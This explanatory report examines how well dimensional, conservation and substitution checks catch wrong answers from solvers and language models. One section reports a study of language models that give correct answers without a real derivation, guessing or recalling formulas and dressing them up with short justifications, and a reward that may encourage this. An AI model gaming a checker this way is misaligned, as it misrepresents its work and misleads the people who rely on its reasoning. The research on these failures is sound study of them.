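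Boundary data do not always determine the answer either. *A hands-on introduction to Physics-Informed Neural Networks for solving partial differential equations* (2024) solved Poisson's equation, which describes electric potentials, for example, with only the slope of the solution given at the edges. The result differed from the expected one by 3.47 at every point. Adding any constant to a solution gives another that satisfies the equation and has the same slopes, so a checker also needs the solution's value at one point.

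### A documented case: physics-informed neural networks

A physics-informed neural network is trained to represent the solution of a differential equation. Given a position and a time, it outputs the value of the field there. Training reduces both the equation's residual at a chosen set of points and the mismatch with the initial and boundary data. It is well documented that these networks can reach a low residual with a wrong answer.

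In *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Leiteritz and Pflüger (2021) trained a physics-informed neural network on a mass on a spring, released from rest at a position of −2. With 68 test points, the network reproduced the oscillation accurately. With 32 random points, it began correctly, then flattened to zero and stayed there. The switch happened in a wide gap between two test points, where the network could violate the equation without penalty. After that it satisfied the equation again, because a mass at rest at zero is a valid solution.

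An energy check would catch this error only if it compared a moment before the switch with one after it. The stretched spring starts with energy and the motionless mass has none, so the totals would differ. If the check compared two moments after the switch, the error would pass because both totals are zero.

*FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a much denser grid of 101 by 101 points for the convection equation. The standard network still produced a field that was wrong by 69 per cent on average, although its combined loss, the quantity that training lowers, was only 0.0133. It failed in the same way from each of 2,000 random starting configurations. Xu and colleagues attributed the failure to rounding in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which made the program stop training too early. In 64-bit arithmetic, the loss fell to 0.000005 and the error to 0.6 per cent.

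Andersen and Matsubara (2026) dispute this explanation in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*. They measured the loss at 10,000 random points that the network had not trained on and found that it stayed high when the solution was wrong. The network had satisfied the equation at its training points but not between them. On the wave equation, training in 64-bit arithmetic also failed when they cut the grid from 10,201 points to 144. Penalising sharp changes in the residual around each point fixed the problem on the small grid, and on the convection equation it worked even in 32-bit arithmetic.

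Andersen and Matsubara's results show that a checker should compute the residual at new points that the solver could not anticipate. The threshold matters too. In Xu and colleagues' results, a threshold of 0.02 would accept both the field with a 69 per cent error and the one with a 0.6 per cent error. The right threshold also varies between problems. Xu and colleagues' standard network had a slightly higher loss on the wave equation (0.0174) than on convection, but a much smaller error (27 per cent).

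A residual can help predict accuracy without being the best predictor. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, trained networks to predict the motion of Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum. The residual, which measured how far each prediction broke exact physical constraints, predicted long-run accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.77. The error on a single step against known data was a better predictor, at 0.93, but the residual can be computed without known data.

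### Balanced reactions that do not occur

In chemistry, the usual conservation check is that each element has the same number of atoms on both sides of the equation and that the total electric charge matches. Checking charge catches some errors that counting atoms misses. For example, Fe³⁺ + Cu → Fe²⁺ + Cu²⁺ has one iron and one copper on each side, but the charge rises from 3 to 4. The correct equation uses two iron ions for each copper atom.

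A balanced equation may still describe a reaction that does not happen. LibreTexts' *Just Because You Can Write It Doesn't Mean That It Will Happen* compares two metals in sulfuric acid:

- Fe + H₂SO₄ → H₂ + FeSO₄
- Cu + H₂SO₄ → H₂ + CuSO₄

Both equations balance, but iron wire gives off hydrogen in the acid and copper does not. In *Overvoltage* (1999), a filmed demonstration from Chemistry Comes Alive!, copper also gives off no hydrogen in hydrochloric acid. An atom count can't show this difference because it contains no information about which metal holds its electrons more tightly.

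The check also cannot detect a reaction written backwards, because the reversed equation is still balanced. Energy checks have the same weakness and would pass a result in which a cup of coffee gets hotter by drawing heat from a cooler room.

Balancing a reaction is a linear problem like the one for dimensions, with one equation for each element. Burning methane in oxygen can produce carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide and water. That makes five substances and three elements, which leaves two independent reactions, one producing carbon dioxide and the other carbon monoxide. Any mixture of the two balances, so balancing can't determine the actual proportions, which depend on the supply of oxygen.

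In *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws*, Joung, Fong and colleagues (2025) measured how much conserving atoms and electrons exactly helps a prediction. Their model, FlowER, represents a reaction as a movement of electrons among a fixed set of atoms, so it cannot create or destroy atoms or electrons. They compared it with a model that writes the product as a string of symbols, without this constraint.

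| | FlowER | String-writing model |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step predictions that conserve all atoms and electrons | 100% | 14.3% |
| Full pathways correct on the first guess | 88.8% | 92.0% |

Enforcing conservation helped FlowER but did not ensure that the model's first answer was right. FlowER did better than the unconstrained model on single steps and when each model had two or more guesses at the recorded pathway. The unconstrained model was slightly better at finding that pathway on the first guess, even though most of its single-step predictions broke conservation.

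Some of FlowER's wrong outputs pass a count of atoms and electrons. About 5 per cent of its outputs were not valid molecules, and some of these had an oxygen atom with four bonds. On 12 types of reaction that were absent from its training data, its accuracy ranged from zero to over 90 per cent, although all its outputs conserved atoms. After training on 32 examples of each type, it exceeded 80 per cent on every type except transamidation, in which one amine replaces another in a molecule. Joung and colleagues suggest that this was because the training data contained many mixtures of these ingredients that did not react. A wrong prediction of no reaction still passes a conservation check, because it leaves the atoms and electrons unchanged.

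### Correct answers that fail the check

A conservation check can also reject correct answers, usually because the programmer applied it to a system that is not closed or left out a form of energy. If the two carts in the earlier example stick together, they move at 2 m/s and the kinetic energy falls from 9 to 6 joules. The missing 3 joules go into heat, sound and deformation. A program that requires kinetic energy to stay constant rejects this correct answer and accepts speeds of 1 and 4 m/s, which are wrong for carts that stick.

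Friction causes the same problem over longer periods. A 2 kg block that slides at 3 m/s and comes to rest loses all 9 joules of its kinetic energy. A motor can add energy from outside. In chemistry, matter may leave the system. If 84 grams of baking soda reacts fully with vinegar in an open bowl, 44 grams of carbon dioxide escapes, so the contents of the bowl should weigh less afterwards.

Chemists also leave substances out of an equation when they care only about the main product. The database record for one reaction from two patents did not list hydrochloric acid, water and oxonium ions, which Joung and colleagues had to add before FlowER could trace the mechanism. An atom count of the original record would have flagged an error, although the reaction is real.

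A developer can limit the check to suitable problems, as Yang did by penalising energy and momentum violations only "when applicable", but then something has to recognise those problems reliably. Another solution is to replace conservation with a balance:

energy after − energy before = energy in − energy out

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael use a version of this, a power balance, for simulated machines with motors and friction. For the sliding block, friction of 1.5 newtons over 6 metres removes 9 joules, and the energy account balances.

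However, the energy balance tests an answer only if the program can calculate the energy flows independently. If the response is allowed to state how much heat the collision produced, it can account for any loss of kinetic energy. For the two carts, final velocities of 2.5 m/s for the cart behind and 1 m/s for the cart in front conserve momentum and leave 2.25 joules to explain as heat. This answer passes, although the cart behind would have to travel through the one in front. A free constant with units weakens a dimensional check in the same way.

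### Choosing the tolerance

If the tolerance is too tight, correct answers fail because of rounding. In the collision at 30 degrees, the squares of the textbook's speeds, 2.6 and 1.5 m/s, add up to 9.01 instead of 9, so a tolerance of 0.1 per cent would reject them.

If the tolerance is loose, the errors that pass can be much larger than the tolerance itself. If the program allows a 5 per cent difference in both the total momentum and the total energy of the two carts, the heavy cart's final velocity can be anywhere from about 0.74 to 1.30 m/s, an error of up to 30 per cent from the correct value of 1 m/s. With a tolerance of 1 per cent, the range narrows to between 0.95 and 1.06 m/s.

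The effect is worse when one body has most of the momentum and energy. If a 10-tonne truck at 20 m/s hits a stationary 1 kg ball elastically, the ball leaves at about 40 m/s. A response that keeps the truck at 20 m/s and gives the ball 150 m/s changes the total momentum by less than 0.1 per cent and the total energy by less than 0.6 per cent, so it passes a check with a 1 per cent tolerance.

A percentage tolerance also doesn't work when the total momentum is zero, as it is for two identical carts that approach each other at the same speed. Any percentage of zero is zero, so even a rounding error would fail the check. The program can avoid this by setting the tolerance as a percentage of the sum of the magnitudes of the individual momenta.

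In simulations, numerical error limits how tight the tolerance can be. Acrobot's standard version advances in steps of 0.2 seconds, and Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that its energy drifts by about 0.36 per cent even when every setting is correct. A 30 per cent error in the mass of one link causes a smaller violation of conservation than this drift, so a check that tolerates the drift misses the wrong mass. When they shortened the step to 0.05 seconds, the drift fell to about 0.0004 per cent, and the same check could detect a 0.1 per cent error in the mass.

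## Consistency checks on derivations and on mathematical answers

A program can check every line of a derivation as well as the final result. This catches errors introduced from one line to the next, such as a dropped exponent. But a derivation can pass the check at every line and still be invalid, because the writer may have left something out or made a wrong assumption.

### A derivation that passes line by line

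A solid ball of mass m starts from rest and rolls without slipping down a ramp of height h. A student derives its speed v at the bottom as follows.

| Line | Dimensional check | Does it follow from earlier lines? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Energy at the top: mgh | Pass | Starting point |
| 2. Energy at the bottom: ½mv² | Pass | Starting point |
| 3. mgh = ½mv² | Pass | Yes, by conservation of energy |
| 4. v² = 2gh | Pass | Yes |
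| 5. v = √(2gh) | Pass | Yes |

The mistake is in line 2. A rolling ball also spins, which adds ⅕mv² to its energy. The correct speed is √(10gh/7), so the student's answer is 18 per cent too high.

An energy check on the final answer catches this error only if the programmer included the rotational energy that the student left out. If the program counts only ½mv², the energies at the top and bottom match and the answer passes. If it also counts the rotational energy, the total at the bottom is 1.4mgh, compared with mgh at the top, and the answer fails.

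The same five lines would be a correct derivation for a block sliding down a frictionless ramp, so a program can find the mistake only by comparing them with the problem.

Unjustified assumptions are hard to detect for a similar reason. The speed of waves on water depends on the depth h, the wavelength λ and the gravitational acceleration g, and dimensional analysis gives √(gh)·f(h/λ) for some function f. In shallow water h/λ is close to zero, and replacing f with a constant gives the correct result. But this step assumes that f behaves regularly in the limit, which usually needs a justification from outside dimensional analysis. Blake Stacey quoted a warning about the step from a textbook by the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld, in an online discussion of dimensional analysis that the mathematician John Baez started in 2006.

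If a student again replaces f with a constant and uses the shallow-water value of 1, they will calculate a speed of 198 m/s for waves 100 metres long on an ocean 4 kilometres deep. The real speed is about 12.5 m/s and hardly depends on the depth, because f falls towards zero as h/λ grows. The student's argument would still pass a dimensional check, because every line has the dimension of a speed.

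A response can also assert the result it was supposed to derive. If a model recalls √(10gh/7) from a textbook and adds a sentence about energy, the answer passes every check, including comparison with a reference answer, even though the derivation is missing.

A derivation can look finished without having been verified. In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) used the language model Claude Opus 4.8 in three ways to design an incentive scheme for university grading. A single unchecked pass produced the most finished-looking derivation and the least verified one. In another run, a second model, OpenAI's Codex, tried to refute the claims and overturned three of them, including the claim that the scheme's payments would balance. Codex also raised many false alarms, so a person had to check each objection. Koren tried only one problem, so the comparison gives no error rate.

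### What replaces units in pure mathematics

Most problems in pure mathematics have no units, but they may have a symmetry that serves the same purpose. In the 2006 discussion, the mathematician Terence Tao described dimensions in terms of such a symmetry. If a change of units multiplies every mass by α, every length by β and every time by γ, it multiplies every force by αβ/γ². The exponents 1, 1 and −2 are the weights of force under this rescaling, and they give its dimension, ML/T².

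In *Dimensional Analysis and Coordinate Systems*, Baez (2006) credits Tao with comparing units to coordinates, which are both arbitrary choices. A dimensional check is therefore a test of symmetry, in which both sides of a formula must change by the same factor when the units change.

The quadratic equation x² + bx + c = 0 has a similar symmetry. If x becomes λx, b becomes λb and c becomes λ²c, every term is multiplied by λ². So x and b have weight 1, c has weight 2, and any correct formula for x must have weight 1. The usual formula, (−b ± √(b² − 4c))/2, has weight 1. This check catches a student who forgets to square b under the root, because b and 4c have different weights, but it misses one who writes +4c instead of −4c, because changing a sign doesn't change the weight.

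Not every equation has such a symmetry. The terms of y = 3x² + 4x have degrees 1, 2 and 1, so if x and y are lengths, the equation adds an area to a length. Baez (2024), in *Dimensional Analysis in Algebra and Geometry*, describes a remedy that Descartes used in 1637. Descartes introduced a length called "unity" and multiplied or divided each term by it until the dimensions matched. With z as the unity, the equation becomes

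yz = 3x² + 4xz

Every term now has degree 2, and setting z = 1 gives back the original. Algebraic geometers call this homogenisation and use it to study curves. It does not help detect errors, because it works just as well on a wrong equation. If a student writes 3x³ for 3x², the equation becomes yz² = 3x³ + 4xz², which also passes the degree check because every term has degree 3. The free factor of z acts like a constant with adjustable units in physics. A degree check is useful only when the problem has a scaling symmetry.

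A program can check other symmetries too, such as whether a function is odd or even. An odd function changes sign when x does, and an even function stays the same. Since sin 3x is odd, any correct formula for it must be odd. The program can also test values of x at which the answer is easy to compute. The table shows these checks applied to the identity sin 3x = 3s − 4s³, where s is sin x.

| Proposed formula | Odd? | Correct at x = π/2? | Correct at x = π/6? |
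|---|---|---|---|
| 3s − 4s³ (correct) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3s − 4s² | No | Yes | No |
| 3s − 3s³ | Yes | No | No |
| 4s − 5s³ | Yes | Yes | No |

The last formula differs from the correct one by s − s³, which is zero only when s is 0, 1 or −1. Substituting almost any value of x would therefore reveal the error, except the values easiest to compute by hand, such as x = 0 and x = π/2.

### Casting out nines

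Casting out nines is an old check on arithmetic, and its false acceptance rate for random errors is easy to calculate. The checker adds a number's digits, then adds the digits of the result, and continues until one digit is left. This digit is the number's remainder after division by 9, with 9 standing for a remainder of 0. If a multiplication is correct, the product of the two factors' digits, reduced the same way, must equal the answer's digit.

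For example, 347 × 86 = 29,842. Repeatedly adding the digits reduces both 347 and 86 to 5, and 5 × 5 = 25, which reduces to 7. The answer 29,842 also reduces to 7, so it passes. The wrong answer 29,852 reduces to 8 and fails.

Checking an answer's remainder after division by 9 passes about one in nine random wrong answers. But it passes every transposition of digits, because swapping digits does not change their sum, which determines the remainder. If the right answer is 29,842, the check passes 29,482 and also 298,420, which has an extra zero.

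The false acceptance rate therefore depends on the mistakes that people make. If 30 per cent of a clerk's errors are transpositions and the rest are random, the check passes about 38 per cent of all the errors. For the same reason, the share of random formulas that a dimensional check rejects may be a poor guide to how many real mistakes it catches.

Casting out elevens, which alternately adds and subtracts the digits, can catch some of the errors that casting out nines misses, including any swap of two different neighbouring digits. Together, the two checks miss only about one random error in 99. Both still miss a swap of digits two places apart, such as 24,892 for 29,842.

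### Substitution and missing solutions

Substituting an answer into the original equation is often a much stronger check, because it tests the answer against the problem itself. For example, squaring both sides of √(x + 2) = x gives x² − x − 2 = 0, which has the solutions 2 and −1. Substitution shows that −1 does not solve the original equation, since √1 is 1, not −1.

Substituting answers back into an equation tests only the solutions that a response proposes, so it doesn't detect missing ones. If a student divides both sides of x² = 2x by x, the result is x = 2. This value satisfies the equation and passes the check, but the student has lost the solution x = 0 because dividing by x is valid only when x is not zero.

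Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, distinguishes correctness (every proposed solution is valid) from completeness (no valid solution is missing). In one of Yin's tests, the correct answer was a = 0 or a = 2. A system proposed only a = 2, which passed a substitution check. The answer failed when Yin used the algebra program SymPy to compute the full set of solutions and compare it with the system's answer.

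This stronger test works only if the program can find every solution itself. Yin suggests stating in advance which problems the test covers, such as polynomial equations up to degree 4. A program that finds every solution is in effect supplying a reference answer, so the developer loses much of the advantage of a check that doesn't need one.

Testing a claim at sample points can also miss errors. The expression (x − 0.24)(x − 0.26) is positive at every multiple of 0.1 but negative between 0.24 and 0.26. In one of Yin's experiments, three wrong answers passed because the sample did not include the values where they fail. A denser sample makes such misses less likely but cannot rule them out.

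Yin also tested a complete system in which a language model split each problem into parts, a SymPy verifier checked the parts, and the model combined the results. The verifier was right on all 42 of its test cases. But on 20 mathematics problems, the system solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time. The system did worse mainly because of how the model split the problems, since the verifier could check a part correctly even if it was the wrong part to solve.

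The verifier found that a discriminant should have been 8m − 4 instead of 16m + 12, and that a final answer had changed from [0, 1] to [−1, 1], which checks on individual steps would have missed. The experiment could not have shown an improvement in accuracy because the model alone solved every problem, so harder problems would be a fairer test.

### Correct answers without a derivation

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, measured how often language models replace a derivation with a shortcut. They define a solution hack as a solution with a correct final answer in which a shortcut, such as a search, a guess or a recalled formula, replaces an essential step of the reasoning the problem is meant to test. The shortcut does not independently establish the answer. An unusual but valid method does not count as a hack.

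In one physics problem, a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope with zero natural length. It got stuck on the tension, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification. In a chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81 per cent metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that the percentage matched, but never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87) or thallium nitrate (77). Both answers were correct. Testing candidate answers would have been legitimate if the model had also ruled out the alternatives.

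To measure how common this is, Ren and colleagues had 21 experts with PhDs label 300 solutions from three leading models. Each solution went to one expert, who did not know whether an automatic auditor had flagged it. The experts judged 35.2 per cent to be hacks. The researchers had deliberately included many flagged solutions, so this figure is not an estimate of the usual rate.

They then used the labels to build an automatic judge that took a majority vote of three language models, none of which judged its own work. They applied the judge to easy textbook problems, competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. The table gives the percentages.

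| | Experts: share hacked | Judge: share of hacks found | Judge: easy problems flagged | Judge: competition problems flagged | Judge: hardest problems flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 45.9 | 76 | 0.5 | 38.3 | 41.3 |
| Physics | 26.5 | 58 | 2.0 | 15.9 | 26.9 |
| Chemistry | 33.0 | 44 | 3.9 | 32.5 | 39.4 |
| All | 35.2 | 61 | 2.2 | 28.3 | 37.4 |

The judge missed 39 per cent of the hacks the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17 per cent of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call its figures lower bounds, but at these error rates that is true only if more than about 30 per cent of the solutions are hacks. Below that share, false alarms would outnumber misses. The judge probably raises fewer false alarms on ordinary solutions than on this sample, since it flagged only 2.2 per cent of the solutions to easy problems.

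The judge had no access to the reference answers, so the flagged shares in the table also include shortcuts that led to wrong answers. Among correct answers, it flagged from 8.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1 per cent for GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model. These flagged answers lacked a derivation, but an answer reward would give them full marks, and they would not count as accepted errors.

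In physics, the judge classed 66 per cent of 139 flagged solutions as formula guessing. This category includes cases where a model recalled a formula, picked one that looked plausible, or chose one based on its dimensions, before fitting or checking the constants. For the falling ball, a model could get C√(gh) from the dimensions and choose C to match a speed it remembered. Ren and colleagues do not report how many of the guesses relied on dimensions. The 66 per cent is also uncertain, because an earlier version of the judge chose the same category as the experts in only 48 per cent of the cases that both had flagged.

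On a set of hard problems, the judge flagged 10.1 per cent of physics solutions from the three leading models for guessing a formula, and only about one in seven of those was correct.

Checking individual steps did not separate hacked solutions from clean ones. Ren and colleagues gave a step checker 109 hacked and 117 clean solutions, all with correct answers. The checker found no error in 14.7 per cent of the hacked solutions, but reported errors in 53 per cent of the clean ones, often because of small slips. A numerical search can be correct at every step and still bypass the analysis that a problem is meant to test.

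Telling the models not to use shortcuts reduced hacking but mostly led them to give up. With the strictest instructions, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3 to 6.9 per cent, and the models declined to answer 22.5 per cent of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived also fell, from 34.7 to 31.3 per cent. On competition mathematics, however, milder instructions raised this share from 51.9 to 56.2 per cent, so some models could produce a derivation when the instructions required one.

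Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning encourages these shortcuts, because rewarding the answer gives a lucky guess the same credit as a derivation. They did not test this by training a model, and they make no causal claim. Their comparison of successive model versions gives mixed evidence. The flagged share fell from 49.5 to 37.0 per cent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7 to 13.4 per cent between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3 per cent in version 4.5 to 20.4 per cent in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2 per cent in version 4.8.

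## What share of errors the checks catch

The share of errors that a check catches depends on which errors are counted. A dimensional check rejects nearly every wrong formula that a program assembles at random from the right symbols. It catches a much smaller share of the mistakes a student might plausibly make. Only language models' mistakes matter for training, and they are the hardest to count. The few studies that sorted them suggest that the check would catch an even smaller share of them.

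### Counting possible formulas

Suppose a ball of mass m moves at speed v in a circle of radius r, and a program guesses that the force on it is

F = mᵃ vᵇ rᶜ

where each exponent is a whole number from −3 to 3. There are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 candidates. Only mv²/r has the dimension of a force, so the check catches all 342 wrong ones.

Now suppose the ball swings in its circle on the end of a string of length s, and the program may also include a power of s. There are 2,401 candidates, and six pass:

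- mv²/r, the correct one
- mv²/s
- mv²s/r²
- mv²r/s²
- mv²s²/r³
- mv²r²/s³

The check still catches 2,395 of the 2,400 wrong candidates, or 99.8 per cent. But a program that picked at random from the six that pass would be right only one time in six. A person might also write the second formula by mistake, since it only confuses the string's length with the circle's radius.

These counts leave out numerical factors. If the program may put ½, 1, 2, π or 4π² in front of the formula, the first problem has 1,715 candidates. Five pass the check, and four of those are wrong. The catch rate is again 99.8 per cent, but if a model always gets the exponents right and errs only in the factor, the check will miss all of its errors.

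The check also catches fewer errors in natural units. Of the original 343 candidates, 35 pass, and the share of wrong candidates that pass rises from zero to about 10 per cent.

Conservation checks look just as strong against random answers. In the earlier elastic collision between a 2 kg cart and a 1 kg cart, there are 169 possible pairs of final velocities if both are whole numbers from −6 to 6 m/s. Seven of these pairs conserve momentum, and only two of those also conserve kinetic energy. But a model that wrongly assumes the carts stick together gets 2 m/s for both, which passes the momentum check.

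### How far units narrow a search

Programs that search for formulas in data benefit from rejecting the many candidates whose units disagree. *Physical Symbolic Optimization* (Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis, 2023) describes a program called Φ-SO, or PhySO, that writes equations one symbol at a time. It applies the rules of dimensional analysis as it writes, so it never tests an equation with inconsistent units. Reinforcement learning trains it to write equations that fit the data.

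A small example shows how much such a rule can remove. Suppose a program is looking for a velocity and can combine a known velocity u, a distance x and a time t, using only addition and division. If it may use up to three quantities, with repeats, it can write 237 expressions. Only 14 are homogeneous and have the dimension of a velocity. Several of these are the same formula in disguise, such as u and t/(t/u), which leaves seven different formulas:

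u, 2u, 3u, x/t, 2x/t, x/(2t) and u + x/t

About 6 per cent of the expressions pass, roughly 20 times the share in the first count of forces. The difference comes entirely from how the program builds its candidates, so a figure for how much the check narrows a search means little without a description of the search.

AI Feynman uses units to reduce the number of inputs before its search begins. The gravitational force between two masses depends on nine quantities: G, the two masses and their six coordinates. By the pi theorem, these form only six independent dimensionless groups, so the unknown function has six inputs. Sampling every combination of ten values per input would then take a million data points instead of a billion.

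Tenachi and colleagues report that Φ-SO was better than every other method they tested at recovering a standard set of physics formulas once noise in the data exceeded 0.1 per cent, and that it still worked with 10 per cent noise. They compared whole programs, so their results do not isolate the effect of using units.

The success of these programs does not show that a dimensional check alone would work well as a reward. The programs use units to eliminate most candidates in a search, then use data to choose among the rest. A program with measurements of x and t can quickly distinguish x/t from 2x/t, but a verifier that checks only dimensions cannot, because the two expressions have the same dimensions.

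### Ten slips in one formula

A list of plausible mistakes gives a different picture from a list of random formulas. Stokes' formula gives the steady speed at which a small ball sinks through a thick liquid:

v = 2(ρₛ − ρ_f)gr²/(9μ)

Here ρₛ and ρ_f are the densities of the ball and the liquid, r is the ball's radius, and μ is the liquid's viscosity, which has the dimension M/(LT). A steel ball with a radius of 1 mm sinks through glycerine at about 10.2 mm/s if the densities are 7,800 and 1,260 kg/m³ and the viscosity is 1.4 Pa·s. The table lists ten possible errors in the formula.

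| Slip | Dimension of the result | Dimensional check | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient 4/9 instead of 2/9 | L/T | Pass | 20.3 mm/s |
| Coefficient 1/18 instead of 2/9 | L/T | Pass | 2.5 mm/s |
| Densities swapped | L/T | Pass | 10.2 mm/s upwards |
| Plus instead of minus | L/T | Pass | 14.1 mm/s |
| Liquid's density left out | L/T | Pass | 12.1 mm/s |
| Diameter used for radius | L/T | Pass | 40.7 mm/s |
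| r instead of r² | 1/T | Fail | none |
| r³ instead of r² | L²/T | Fail | none |
| g left out | T | Fail | none |
| μ in the numerator | M²/(LT³) | Fail | none |

Six of the ten pass, for the reasons the pi theorem gives. The coefficient 1/18 is an especially natural mistake because it is correct when the formula uses the ball's diameter. Some of the six would fail stronger tests, such as checking whether the ball stays still when its density equals the liquid's.

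The tally illustrates the problem but does not estimate the share of models' errors that the check would catch. The 40 per cent figure depends on which errors are listed, and adding two more wrong coefficients would lower it to 33 per cent. The share also depends on how often models make each error. If a model made each of the six slips that pass the check three times as often as each of the other four, the check would catch 4 errors in every 22, or 18 per cent.

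The catch rate also depends on what the model submits. Suppose the problem asks for a number, and the model uses r instead of r². It gets 10.2 and writes "10.2 m/s" because the answer should be a speed. The result is a thousand times too large, but its unit is right. If the program receives only the final number and its unit, all ten slips can pass.

### What experts found in models' wrong answers

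The best evidence on actual errors comes from engineering. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) generated problems from 150 templates, each written as code that also calculates every intermediate quantity in the solution. Three expert engineers then read each of 137 wrong answers from four models and explained what went wrong, for a total of 411 readings.

Each expert went down a list of error categories, ordered from most to least fundamental, and chose the first that applied. The table keeps that order, and its last column gives the number of answers for which at least two of the three experts chose the same category.

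| Category | Readings | Answers with this majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7 | 3 |
| Setup or assumption | 37 | 13 |
| Formula or principle | 73 | 23 |
| Unit | 1 | 0 |
| Sign or direction | 11 | 4 |
| Calculation | 261 | 87 |
| No error | 21 | 7 |

An expert identified a unit error in only one of 411 readings. The answer came from gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of the four models, on an advanced problem. The other two experts put the same answer in a different category. The experts generally agreed closely, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the low number.

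Calculation slips made up two-thirds of the 390 readings that found an error. A dimensional check is poorly suited to catching these. If a model multiplies 3 m/s by 4 s and gets 15 m, the check misses the error because the unit is correct.

The format of the answers also limits what the checks can catch. Only nine of the 150 templates ask for a symbolic answer, and for most of the others a check on the final answer could examine only a unit. The olympiad-level problems in *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), collected from students' training materials, suit such checks better. Of their answers, 76 per cent are symbolic expressions or equations, which a program can check symbol by symbol, but another 11 per cent are qualitative conclusions, which have no dimension.

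Another simple check did catch a substantial share of the errors in engineering solutions. Gull and colleagues wrote a program that recomputes each calculation a model displays, using the numbers the model printed. Like a dimensional check, it needs no reference answer. They tested it on 300 responses from five other models, after experts had labelled each step of the responses. The program found 32 per cent of the wrong steps, and 87 per cent of the steps it flagged were wrong. It targets the kind of mistake that the experts saw most often.

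### Error counts from other benchmarks

Unit errors are also rare in answers to the 520 problems of *CMPhysBench*. The researchers asked GPT-4o to label the wrong answers of 17 models using eight types of error, one of which covered both inconsistent dimensions and incorrect unit conversions. GPT-4o used that label zero to six times per model, out of roughly 300 to 460 labels. Across all the models, it made up 49 of 6,476 labels, or 0.8 per cent.

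The stronger models did not make fewer unit errors. OpenAI's o1 made six, and Llama 3.1 70B, a much weaker model on this benchmark, made two. These counts are too small to rank the models, but there is no sign here that weak models make many unit errors.

GPT-4o's labels are less trustworthy than the engineers' readings. In a comparison of grading methods on this benchmark, GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of only 0.56 with those of human experts. GPT-4o could also assign several error types to one answer but apparently seldom did, since o3 got at least about 370 of the 520 problems wrong and GPT-4o produced only 296 labels for it. If an answer had both a conceptual error and a dimensional error, GPT-4o may therefore not have recorded the dimensional one.

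Three other benchmarks from 2026 have no category for units. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to derive published results in theoretical physics and work out what changes when the assumptions do. The third is the olympiad collection, whose researchers sorted 100 wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

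| Source | Errors counted | Unit errors | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull and colleagues | 390 expert readings | 0.3% | Calculation, 67% |
| *CMPhysBench* | 6,476 labels | 0.8% | Misuse of concepts or models, 58% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 295 wrong parts of problems, changed assumptions, no tools | No category | Calculation, 42% |
| Liu and colleagues | Failures of the better-scoring half of models | No category | Not following instructions, 32% |
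| Xu and colleagues | 100 wrong answers | No category | Misreading the physical situation, 31% |

Unit errors may have been counted under other categories. For example, Liu and colleagues counted a lost factor or a dropped term as a calculation error, and a lost factor may or may not have a dimension. Still, the lack of a separate category suggests that the researchers did not see unit errors as a major problem.

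Several categories contain mistakes that no dimensional check could catch. In the quantum field theory problems, "not following instructions" includes correct answers that the model failed to put in the required box. In the theoretical physics problems, 74 of the 295 errors were incomplete or unsupported arguments, and a program can't check the dimensions of steps that the model left out.

Published examples of wrong answers give another hint. Liu and colleagues print one for each of their four categories, and a dimensional check would pass them all:

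- GPT-5.6 Luna miscounted the lines in a diagram. The answer is a pure number, so the error cannot affect its dimension.
- GPT-5.6 Terra used 4λ²v² for the square of a particle's mass, where the correct expression is 2λ²v².
- Kimi K3 derived the right charge, then multiplied it by the coupling e to get a more familiar formula. In the natural units of the field, e is dimensionless.
- Claude Sonnet 5 found the right answer but did not box it.

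In an example from *CMPhysBench*, a particle of mass M decays into two particles of mass m, and the strength of the interaction is μ. The correct lifetime is

τ = 8πM²/(μ²√(M² − 4m²))

Both o3 and DeepSeek-R1 gave an answer with 32 in place of 8. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly and then confirmed that its answer had units of time, a check the two wrong answers would also have passed.

These six examples aren't a representative sample, because researchers pick clear examples to print. They do show that strong models sometimes omit factors of 2 and 4.

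### What the labels leave out

A dimensional check may catch more than the less than 1 per cent of errors that experts label as dimensional, because they label each mistake by its main cause, while the check rejects any answer with inconsistent dimensions. If a model recalls the wrong formula and that formula also has the wrong units, an expert will probably label the error "formula", but the check will still reject the answer.

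The order of the engineers' categories gives a rough upper limit on the share of readings with a broken unit. "Unit" came after "hallucination", "setup" and "formula", so the 117 readings in those three categories could also include broken units. Adding the one explicit unit error gives 118 out of 390, or 30 per cent. The limit leaves out "calculation" because it came after "unit", so an expert who noticed a broken unit should not have chosen it.

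That limit is only 8 per cent on easy problems, because nearly all the errors were calculation slips, but 36 per cent on advanced problems, because wrong formulas were far more common there.

The 30 per cent is an upper limit only if the experts noticed every dimensional error and classed it as a unit error. An expert who saw r in place of r² might have called it a calculation error. But the actual figure could also be far below 30 per cent, because many wrong formulas have the right dimensions. Six of the ten slips in Stokes' formula, for example, leave its dimensions unchanged.

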